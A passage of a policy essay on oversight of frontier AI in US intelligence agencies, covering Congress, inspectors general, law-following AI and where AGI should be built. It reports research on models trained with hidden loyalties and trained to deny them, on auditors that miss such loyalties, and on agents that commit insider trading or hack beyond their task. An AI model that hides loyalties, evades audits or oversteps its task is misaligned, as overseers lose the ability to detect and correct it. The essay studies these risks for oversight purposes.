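Experiments support the narrower claim that AI systems refuse improper requests less often than people do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people for the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so lying was profitable. In one study, participants wrote instructions for a person or an AI model to report the rolls for them. When the instructions called for as much cheating as possible, about half of the human agents refused, although they earned more by complying. The AI models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually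 did not eliminate it. The stakes were only a few cents. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the gap may be smaller with current systems.

The same researchers found that people cheat more when they can leave the method to a machine. When participants reported their own rolls, 95 percent were honest. Others had a machine report for them and set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"; only about 15 percent of them chose full accuracy. When participants had to give instructions in words, there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to.

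Setting the dial resembles a president's hint about a covert operation, except that a subordinate had to understand the hint and could later testify about the conversation.

### Secret loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe AI systems with a *secret loyalty*, which would appear to serve an organization but act for one person or a small group when it mattered. The head of an AI project could train this loyalty into a system that then passed its security tests. If AI systems later did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to them.

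An AI system with a secret loyalty would be a new problem for overseers. The FBI agents who worked on COINTELPRO knew what they were doing and could tell a Senate committee about it. The staff of an agency using such a system might not know about its loyalty, and might honestly testify that it worked for the government.

There is no public evidence that any agency has an AI system with a secret loyalty, but small experiments show that the basic technique for making one works. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and then trained them not to admit to these behaviors. The models still showed the behaviors afterward but confessed to them much less often when asked. Nobody has demonstrated a loyalty that stays hidden through years of use and then helps someone take power, which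 would be far harder to achieve.

Outside experts are one protection against an AI with a secret loyalty to a particular person or group. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), such a loyalty would probably be easier to hide if only one project were building AGI, because fewer independent people would have the skill to expose it. A classified model inside an intelligence agency would get even less outside scrutiny.

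### Insiders after Snowden

Leaks exposed both Stellar Wind and the bulk collection of telephone records, and the NSA has since tried to make leaking harder. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer after the Snowden disclosures, described the changes in an interview for Tschirhart and Stockton's *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). "We had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats," she said. Two authorized people must now approve decisions that involve sensitive data or high-risk tasks. The agency also monitors employees for unusual behavior, and independent audits look for violations of the security rules. Neuberger helped run this program, so her account is better evidence of what the NSA intended than of how well the controls work.

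Some of these controls could also prevent abuse. An employee who needs a colleague's approval will find it harder to look up a former girlfriend's messages or tamper with a model. Agencies also need security because anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, has in effect stolen it. But monitoring that catches spies copying files will also catch whistleblowers.

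An agency would probably guard an AGI project even more closely. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a report on AI security by the research organization RAND, told Tschirhart and Stockton that such a project would need the highest of the report's five security levels. This would probably mean isolated computers and strict limits on who could move between laboratories. Nevo added that the most extreme rules would only need to apply to the small groups working directly on the frontier models. The people in those groups would also be the best placed to notice a secret loyalty or an illegal use.

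### Overseers who cannot keep up

In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote that he could not evaluate Stellar Wind, partly because he was not a technician. In 2009, the NSA told the FISA court that no single person had understood the whole technical system behind its telephone program. Frontier AI is harder to understand than either program, because developers train a model instead of writing out the rules it follows.

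*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a model's new abilities can surprise even its developers, and that the science of testing models is still young. In a government project, the technical staff working with a model would be the first to learn of a danger, and everyone else would rely on them to report it. Their report would have to pass through several more people to reach a congressional committee.

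The agencies can report urgent news quickly when they want to. In 1959 they began using a system called CRITIC to alert the president and other top officials to national security threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, who suggests a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities. But CRITIC served the executive branch. The FISA court had to wait more than two and a half years to learn that the NSA was breaking the court's rule on searches of telephone records.

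An organization may not know what its own AI agents have done. These are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which AI agents seeking profit engaged in insider trading without being told to. Suppose an intelligence agency tells its AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own network, and they break into an outside company's computers along the way. If nobody reads the agents' logs, the staff may learn of the break-in only when the company complains. Even with a duty to keep Congress informed, the agency cannot report a break-in it has not discovered, and an inspector who questioned its staff would get honest but wrong answers.

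### Records that overseers could read

AI could also leave better evidence than the plots to kill Castro did, since officials discussed those plots in euphemisms. If an analyst has to type a request to an AI system, the system can record the request, the data it used and its answer. An inspector could later check what the analyst asked for without relying on anyone's memory.

Overseers could also afford to read far more. Assuming 400 tokens a page and the price used for the telegrams, a model could read the six million pages behind the Senate's study of the CIA's interrogation program for about $12,000. Software could do a first search of a collection as large as the FBI case files that the Church Committee left unsearched, though people would still have to check what it found against the originals.

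Oversight of an agency's AI depends on who controls the records. The NSA destroyed the files of its drug program, the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes, and the FBI had filters that left no log of its agents' searches. An agency that keeps the only copy of an AI system's logs could delete or alter them too. Even a complete log might show that a model put someone's name on a list but not why.

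### AI that audits AI

Auditors could also use AI to look for hidden behavior in an agency's models. In AuditBench, an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It questioned each of 56 models trained to hide a behavior, then made ten guesses about what that behavior was. Using only ordinary conversation, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write many different texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

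With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80 percent of the time when the researchers had implanted the behavior by training the model on documents describing it. The auditor did much worse when they had trained the model on examples of the behavior and then trained it not to confess, using the tougher of two methods.

A real auditor would have a harder task because, unlike the AuditBench auditor, they wouldn't know that there was something to find. Better auditing models than Haiku 4.5 exist, and using one might make the task easier. But someone who planted a secret loyalty in a model could keep training that model until the known auditing tools no longer found it.

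O'Keefe and colleagues think that trusted AI systems may become people's main way to supervise AI that is too capable for them to judge unaided. An agency should not choose which auditing system to trust, because if it supplies both the model and the auditor, whoever planted a loyalty in the model could plant the same one in the auditor.

### Models that refuse

A model that refused improper orders might partly replace the official who objects. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models requests for help with taking power from someone else, and on average the models refused 23.6 percent of them. They refused 13.8 percent when the power would be taken from an individual and 41.3 percent when it would be taken from a whole society. The low average does not show that models would help with a crime, because the requests did not specify a method and a person can take power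 lawfully, for instance by winning a promotion.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested that more directly. In its scenario, which the researchers ran ten times with each model, a chief executive tells an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violence for the company's profit. The agent followed the illegal instructions in most runs, but OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude always refused, while GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, always complied.

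The spread suggests that developers can train models to refuse such instructions, but that many have not done so reliably. Developers can also build models that refuse less, such as the "helpful-only" version of Claude that Sheshadri and colleagues used to create some of their training examples. An agency that trains its own model or adapts an open one can decide what the model will refuse. Refusals may then stop a junior analyst from misusing the system, but not a director who can have it retrained. Companies' limits on surveillance also offer little protection once an agency can switch suppliers.

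### AI designed to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a stronger version of refusal, in which the law would require AI agents in high-stakes jobs, including government work, to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they serve order otherwise. They think programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier scholars mostly imagined, because current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. Future systems could look up new rulings and consult lawyers in hard cases.

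In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that the government should verify this obedience before giving AI agents any of its powers. Researchers are starting to develop tests for it. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski and Ibrahim (2025) give agents innocent requests that they can carry out either legally or illegally under European law, and check whether agents comply more often when given the text of the law.

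Law-following AI is still a new and disputed idea. More than forty scholars discussed it in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not present their views as a consensus. One open question is how a machine can have legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines this approach critically.

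Past programs give some idea of what law-following AI would prevent. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal, so a law-following system should refuse to help with a similar program. It should also refuse to help prepare false statements to Congress like Oliver North's.

Such a system would have been much less useful against Stellar Wind or the bulk collection of telephone records. A secret Justice Department opinion declared Stellar Wind lawful, and the FISA court approved the telephone records program for years. A system that accepted those judgments would have helped with both programs. To refuse, it would have had to put its own reading of the law above that of the Justice Department or a court, and few people would want to give a machine that power. The agency might also control what information the system received. If the agency described a program falsely, as the CIA did to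 the Justice Department's lawyers, even a system that carefully followed the law could approve something illegal.

An AI with a strong disposition to follow rules could also make abuses harder to expose. *Blind Refusal* (2026) studies language models that refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or illegitimate. An employee who wanted to give a reporter evidence of an illegal program would have to break secrecy rules, and such a model might refuse to help.

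## What would present law require of an intelligence-run AI effort?

Congress has not written a law for an intelligence agency that builds its own frontier model, so officials would have to apply older laws on intelligence, spending and surveillance. Suppose the NSA pays a company $5 billion to train such a model in a classified facility. NSA analysts then use it to look for people in the United States who are helping foreign spies. Later the president orders the agency to use the model to write propaganda meant to secretly sway an election abroad.

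| Step | Who must be told | Who must approve | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Intelligence committees, probably | Agency head; Congress, for the money | President; Congress, through money or a new law |
| Use at home | Intelligence committees | FISA court, for new surveillance; attorney general, for rules on Americans' data | President; FISA court, within its jurisdiction; other courts, if someone can sue |
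| Secret influence abroad | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders | President, in writing | President; Congress, through money or a new law |

The company could also refuse to take part, though the June 2026 directive tells agencies not to depend on suppliers who might.

### Would Congress have to know about the training?

The president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Agency heads have a similar duty under 50 U.S.C. § 3092, which covers activities "carried out for or on behalf of" an agency. The NSA therefore couldn't avoid reporting by hiring a contractor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed*, Congress meant the committees to get complete and timely notice.

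The Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* impose a duty to report to the committees but do not make their approval a condition for starting anything. Members who objected to the model would have to cut off its funding or pass a law against it, which the president could veto.

It is less clear whether training a model is an "intelligence activity". The statute specifies only that the term includes covert actions and financial intelligence, as PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3091* notes, and never fully defines it. A lawyer who wanted to avoid reporting could argue that training is research, or the purchase of a computer system, and that the duty to report begins when analysts use the model to produce intelligence.

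This argument is weak for the NSA's model. Executive Order 12333 defines intelligence activities as whatever the order authorizes intelligence agencies to do, and it authorizes research and development. It would also be hard to call a $5 billion spying tool insignificant. The argument gets stronger as the agency's part shrinks. If the company was going to train the model anyway, and the NSA only lent it a building and some staff, the training might count as the company's own activity. The committees could still demand information about the NSA's part, but they would need to know enough about it to ask.

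Agency heads must report to the congressional intelligence committees only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. This gives an agency some room to decide how and when it briefs the committees, but the law does not authorize it to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. The law sets no specific penalty for failing to report, although lying to Congress is a crime.

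### Who pays for the model?

Congress has more control over money. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 504 of the National Security Act requires Congress to authorize funds for specific intelligence activities, not just for an agency in general. The main intelligence budget was $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, so the NSA's model would use about 6.5 percent of a year's budget. Even if the NSA spread the cost over several years, the committees' staff would probably ask what it was for.

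Putting the AI effort in a compartment would limit the number of people who could ask about it. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, must notify the congressional defense committees 30 days before it begins a *special access program*, its term for certain tightly restricted projects. For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary can waive the usual reports and inform only the leading members of each committee. Those few legislators would then have to judge the model and could not discuss it with most of their colleagues.

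Private capital is a bigger problem. Suppose the company pays the $5 billion itself, because it also plans to sell a version to businesses, and the NSA pays $100 million a year to use the finished model. Congress would see a software contract worth about an eighth of 1 percent of the intelligence budget. Congress could refuse to renew it, but the model would already exist.

After the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials used foreign and private money to get around a ban, Congress extended section 504 to money it had not appropriated. An intelligence agency may spend such money only on activities that it reports to Congress under agreed procedures. But this rule applies only to funds "available to" the agency. It is not clear that a company spending its own money on its own computers has made any funds available to the NSA, even if NSA officials helped choose what the model would learn.

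Other laws rule out some variations. Agencies generally cannot accept gifts to supplement their budgets unless Congress has allowed it. Officials also cannot promise to buy $5 billion worth of service in future years before Congress has provided the money, which makes it harder for them to reassure a company's investors. A company that expects enough commercial customers would not need that promise, however. Congress could still investigate the company or regulate it directly, but the work could start without Congress's consent, and Congress can refuse most easily at the start.

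### What could the model learn from?

The FISA court has no general authority over AI. It would become involved if the NSA needed an order to collect training data, or wanted to train a model on messages it had already collected under the court's supervision. The court approves rules on how long the agency may keep Americans' information from those messages and how it may use it. A language model can memorize passages from its training data, so it might still be able to reproduce an American's email after the agency had deleted it. FISA does not specify whether such a model counts as a copy of the email.

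The NSA could avoid the question by training only on data outside the court's jurisdiction, such as most of what it collects abroad and records it buys from data brokers. Executive Order 12333 would still require the agency to follow rules approved by the attorney general when it handles information about Americans. Those rules do limit the agency, but one part of the executive branch writes them and another approves them.

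### The 2024 memorandum and what replaced it

For about nineteen months, the NSA would also have had to follow rules made for AI. President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, along with a framework that listed things agencies must not do with AI in national security work. They could not use it to:

- track or profile people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech;
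- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- infer people's emotions, with narrow exceptions, or infer their politics, religion or race from biometric data alone;
- remove human control from steps critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

Other uses counted as "high-impact". Agencies had to test those systems, assess their risks and keep people in charge, though officials could waive some of these requirements. The framework did not forbid agencies to build powerful models, and nobody outside the executive branch could enforce it. But it gave inspectors and employees with doubts a specific list to check a program against. It would have forbidden an NSA analyst to ask the new model for a list of everyone who attended an antiwar march, even if a secret legal opinion held that the surveillance laws allowed it.

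In June 2026, President Trump's directive on AI in national security revoked the memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) accused the memorandum of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates". *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the directive also revoked the associated guidance, so the list of prohibited uses appears to be gone. Its replacement bans using AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. EPIC objected that it gives agencies little information about how to protect privacy and civil liberties in practice.

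Some of the old prohibitions repeated existing law, so their loss changes little. The ban on "unlawfully" suppressing speech, for example, added nothing to the First Amendment. The restrictions on reading emotions and on guessing people's politics from their faces went further than existing law, and a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't replace them. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the June directives as a turn toward caution, after an earlier policy that left technology companies fairly unrestricted. That may be right about the companies, but the agencies now have fewer explicit limits.

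More rules may follow. The directive ordered the president's budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

The rules for civilian agencies would hardly apply to the NSA's model. The budget office's April 2025 memorandum on government AI does not cover AI in national security systems, and Reason warned that it could exempt the intelligence agencies from safeguards that apply elsewhere. A system can qualify as a national security system because it involves intelligence activities. An agency that claimed the exemption on this ground could hardly then tell Congress that training the model was not an intelligence activity. But the agency might avoid the contradiction, because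 a system can also qualify by handling classified information.

In its recent defense and intelligence authorization acts, Congress has mostly ordered new offices, policies and studies. It gave a statutory basis to the NSA's AI Security Center, which works on protecting AI systems. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. Congress should learn more about military AI from these measures, but they don't require an agency to get Congress's permission before training a frontier model.

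### Using the model at home and abroad

The NSA would normally need a FISA court order before using the model to monitor an American's calls or emails inside the country. It would usually need no new order to run the model on data it already held or had bought, though searches of Section 702 data have their own restrictions. As with the NSA's bulk telephone records, much would depend on what the agency told the court about how the system worked.

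The legal requirements abroad depend on what the model does. If the NSA used it to break into a foreign ministry's network and read the mail, that would be intelligence collection. The NSA would have to tell the committees about it, but the president would not have to sign anything.

The election propaganda would be a *covert action*, an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The president would have to sign a finding that identifies the foreign policy objectives the operation supports and names the agencies involved. The finding could not authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute. The law also prohibits covert action intended to influence American politics, opinion or media. AI-written propaganda could easily reach American readers through social media, but this would not break the rule unless somebody intended it.

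The president must normally report a finding to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. As in the 1980s, he may in extraordinary circumstances tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders in each chamber and the leading members of the two committees. He must now at least tell the other committee members that a finding exists and describe it in general terms. If he gives no advance notice, he must explain the delay.

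The Gang of Eight rule applies only to covert action, so the president could not properly use it to hide the *training* of the model from the full committees. He might anyway, as Bush did with Stellar Wind, which was not a covert action either.

The president might also give the operation to the military. In 2018 Congress classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which doesn't require a presidential finding. If military hackers used an AI model to disable a foreign power station, the armed services committees would generally be notified within 48 hours, and the intelligence committees might have no formal role. The committees overseeing the model's use could therefore change from one day to the next.

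### If somebody inside objects

Suppose an engineer at the contractor finds that the NSA is using the model to identify protesters. She can take a classified complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, the engineer can go to the committees herself, but she must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for protecting secrets.

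Her complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a violation of law, and it must relate to an "intelligence activity". In 2019, an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general for the intelligence community found the complaint credible and urgent. The Office of Legal Counsel decided that it did not concern an intelligence activity under the intelligence director's authority, and the director withheld it. The committees got it after a public outcry. Congress has since changed the definition of an urgent concern, but it still refers to an intelligence activity. An agency that considered training mere research could raise the same objection to withhold a complaint about how it had trained the model.

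The law bars agencies from punishing intelligence employees or contractors for using these channels. But it leaves enforcement to the president, so the engineer could not simply sue over a reprisal as many other workers can. If she gave classified facts to a reporter, the law would not protect her, and the government could prosecute her. If the company had trained the model with its own money, outside any intelligence contract, she might not qualify to use these channels at all.

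The inspector general could also start an investigation without her. Inspectors general have access to an agency's files and staff, so they are better placed than a congressional committee to find out what a model has been doing, but they cannot order the agency to stop. The defense secretary can block an investigation into intelligence matters to protect national security, though Congress must then be told.

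The larger weakness is that the president can dismiss the inspectors general. In April 2020 Trump fired Michael Atkinson, who had handled the Ukraine complaint. In January 2025 the White House fired inspectors general en masse in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of them sued. None of the eight came from the NSA or the CIA, but one was the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office can investigate the NSA.

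In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law on removing inspectors general, which requires notice and specific reasons for each removal. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had dismissed, because he could give 30 days' notice and then lawfully dismiss them again. The case resumed in July 2026, when Reyes told both sides to prepare to ask for judgment without a trial. Even if the former inspectors general win, they seem more likely to receive back pay than to return to their jobs.

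### An oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could examine the NSA's use of the model and publish a report, as it did on the telephone program, but it can't stop a program. Its authority covers only work against terrorism, so a search for people helping foreign spies might fall outside it.

The board is also too depleted to do much. In January 2025 Trump fired its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them that May, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. Walton, a former FISA court judge, reasoned that members whom the president could fire at will would be "beholden to the very authority" they were meant to oversee, according to the National Law Review. That summer the D.C.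 Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order while the government appealed, so the two stayed out of office.

The dispute is partly about what Congress meant. The Justice Department argues that the statute doesn't clearly protect board members from removal, and that Congress was unlikely to have intended such a protection without writing it down, according to MLex's summary of its brief, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). The fired members answer that Congress rewrote the law in 2007 to make the board independent. It moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a clause under which members served at his pleasure. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer made this argument to the appeals court in November 2026, the latest known step in the case.

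The deleted clause is good evidence for the members' position. But Congress had explicitly protected officials before, at the Federal Trade Commission, and it did not do so here.

### The president's constitutional argument

Even a clear protection against dismissal might be unconstitutional. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president and requires him to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. The administration argues that he cannot do this unless he can dismiss the people who use that power for him.

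The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission. By 6 votes to 3, it overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such officials from dismissal at will. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Victory! SCOTUS Upends Humphrey’s Executor* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that subordinates "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them. America First Legal, a group allied with Trump, has argued similarly that he should be able to dismiss inspectors general at will.

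This argument is serious on democratic as well as legal grounds, because voters who can remove a president have no way to remove an inspector general who obstructs the policies they voted for. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that some independence lets agencies deal with complex problems without "absolute partisan control", according to Mountain Media News' *High court issues split decisions on Trump’s control of executive board members*.

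Roberts's chain of accountability is weakest in secret work. Voters cannot punish a president for a program they have never heard of, and he can fire the officials who might have uncovered it. But Congress can hire its own investigators, whom no president can dismiss. A defender of the ruling can fairly ask why Congress should rely on the president's staff to watch him.

*Slaughter* does not necessarily settle the oversight board's case. Roberts relied on the trade commission's power to make binding rules and bring enforcement suits, and the board can do neither. The justices also treated the Federal Reserve differently that day, voting 5 to 4 to leave one of its governors in office for now. Still, the trend favors the president. In October 2026 the Court left in place his firing of a member of the National Labor Relations Board, as The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power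 Over Independent Agencies* reported.

The administration has claimed the same power over career staff, with less success. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman ruled against the administration in the case of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the department had fired in an email citing Article II. He wrote that accepting the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). The ruling would help few of the people working on the NSA's model, because the civil service protections at issue exclude most NSA employees and do not cover a contractor's staff.

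## Would advanced AI be better overseen somewhere else?

The intelligence agencies' record is a reason to build advanced AI elsewhere only if oversight would work better there. The most likely alternatives are the Defense Department, the Energy Department, a civilian public body such as NASA, and the private companies that build frontier models now.

### The case for a national security project

The best-known advocate of a government project is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading companies would probably merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that worked for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*,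 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current course.

Aschenbrenner's main argument is that an elected government should command *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people, because he expects it to be the most powerful military weapon in the world, at least at first. Democracies put such weapons under elected governments. Nobody would let a chief executive or a nonprofit board command the nuclear arsenal, and nobody tries to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies their own. The US military could already seize power, but he says laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for hundreds of years. The AI companies' special governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested".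 He was probably thinking of OpenAI, whose board fired Altman in November 2023 and saw him return within days.

This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to one executive, but a weaker one for trusting the government, because advanced AI could replace the people whose refusal he relies on. He accepts this point about companies, saying in a footnote that a chief executive would not need his employees' cooperation to stage a coup, because AI would already be doing most of their work. A president with the same system might not need the generals' cooperation. The checks he praises have also restrained the army better than the intelligence agencies. The Constitution and the courts, for example, did not prevent COINTELPRO.

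Aschenbrenner also argues that competing companies would be tempted to neglect safety, whereas a government project with a clear lead could slow down. But he isn't confident that the government would run it competently, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out what checks it would need. He suggests requiring the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, because Congress as a whole, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project.

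His other major argument is that Chinese spies could easily steal a private company's best model, which would make the company's safety precautions worthless because China could run the model without them. He thinks the government would have to vet and constantly monitor the researchers, restrict their freedom to leave and guard the data centers to prevent this. In this chapter he mostly asserts that companies could not protect their models on their own. Government projects also leak. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union atomic bomb secrets from Los Alamos, and Snowden took his documents from the NSA.

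The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. The report proposed letting the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and giving AI supplies a top-priority defense rating.

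Neither of these measures deals with oversight, and multiyear contracts could weaken Congress's year-to-year control of the money. On a smaller matter, the commission did recommend that the Commerce Department tell the relevant congressional committees within 30 days whenever it licenses exports to companies on a trade blacklist.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge and the president's "AI czar" overseeing the project. Since October 2026 that czar has been the Director of National Intelligence, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). No such project is publicly known, but if the government followed the memo today, the head of the intelligence community would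 oversee a military project.

### The case against centralizing

Forethought, the research group that studied AI-enabled coups, compared a single Western AGI project with several competing ones. Its best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It would remove the rivals who have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would give everyone else less access to advanced AI, since a monopoly has less reason to sell its best system. It would also tie the project more closely to the government, because a president can pay closer attention to one project than to several.

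A well-designed project could limit these dangers, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But Forethought points out that officials could reverse such policies, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive. It also asks what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it became immensely powerful.

Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but a more attractive target. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies, so the risk of theft is a clearer argument for government help with security than for a government project.

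Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and its conclusion very uncertain. The conclusion could be wrong if good enough security is possible only in a single project, if regulation fails to stop companies from cutting corners on safety, or if AI that escapes human control is a greater danger than concentrated power. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10 percent, lower than many people do. It thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

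In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, object mainly to secrecy. They argue that democracy depends on spreading power out, and that a secret, militarized project would concentrate it and make the public suspicious of AI. They prefer the model of the Apollo program, which cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, roughly 0.4 percent of GDP a year, but was public and civilian. They cite nuclear power as a warning. They say it lost the public's trust partly because people associated it with the bomb, although it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years.

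The nuclear comparison is loose, since high construction costs also held reactors back. Chessen and Martell say frontier models could cost $100 billion each to train by 2027, and they accept that these models will need protection from theft. A program that has to guard its models cannot be as open as they would like.

The disagreement with Aschenbrenner depends largely on what AGI would be like. If it is mainly a weapon, each additional owner adds to the danger, and his comparison with nuclear arsenals is apt. If it is more like electricity, useful in almost every kind of work, a single owner would have power over everyone who depends on it. Chessen and Martell take the second view. There is some evidence for both views, since companies now sell AI for ordinary office work and also restrict models that are unusually good at hacking.

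In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control of any kind. He observes that every major technological revolution has led to calls for central management. That is a reason to be wary of such calls, but the call for central management of AI could still be right.

### Four homes compared

The table gives rough judgments of how each home would probably compare under present law.

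| Home | Secrecy | Duty to report | Outside scrutiny | Coercive powers | Security against theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Very high | Broad | Very little | Spying, covert action | Strong |
| Defense or Energy Department | High | Broad, with exceptions | Little | Armed force (Defense) | Strong |
| Civilian public body | Low | Moderate | Most | Few | Uncertain |
| Private companies | Moderate | Slight | Moderate | None by law | Doubtful |

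An intelligence agency classifies most of its work, but a military project could be just as secret, as the Army's Manhattan Project was. The NSA is already part of the Defense Department, so moving an AI project from there to another part of the Pentagon might change little. A civilian body would publish its budget and much of its work unless someone decided to classify it. Companies keep trade secrets, but anyone can test the products they sell.

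The intelligence agencies have the broadest duty to report to Congress, though that duty did not stop the CIA from misinforming Congress about its interrogations. The Pentagon can limit reports on its most sensitive programs to a few members. A civilian body would have to justify its budget at public hearings. KUNR notes that Congress has passed no law broadly regulating AI, so companies have to tell it very little.

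Outsiders could see the most at a civilian body, where researchers could publish and reporters could request records. How much they could see at a company is harder to judge. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for taking AI companies from their owners without compensation, partly because most people have "no visibility into the labs". But some of his evidence comes from Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". An NSA engineer who supported a similar accusation with classified details could go to prison.

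Coercive powers matter most when the organization that holds them also has the AI. The NSA can lawfully intercept messages and already holds an enormous number. With its own AGI system, it could search them without another agency's help. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, would have to ask the NSA for the messages, and officials at either agency could object. Companies have no legal power to wiretap or arrest anyone, though Aschenbrenner would reply that a company with superintelligence might not need it.

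The agencies and the weapons laboratories are best at preventing theft because they have decades of experience vetting people and isolating computers. A civilian body or a company could borrow that expertise, but intelligence officers might then monitor its staff, including whistleblowers.

By these judgments, advanced AI would be easiest to oversee in a civilian body and hardest in an intelligence agency. If the risk of theft is serious enough to require a classified project, the Energy Department looks like a better choice than the NSA, because it can guard secrets but has less power to use AI against citizens.

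Some proposals would combine public and private control. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, which would give the government voting shares and equal representation on their boards. *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* reports this proposal and an objection from the publisher Steve Forbes, who says a government that owns AI companies would be both regulator and participant. That dual role is a problem for oversight because the government would profit from the companies it regulates, even though it would also see far more of what they do.

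### Would a president simply give the order elsewhere?

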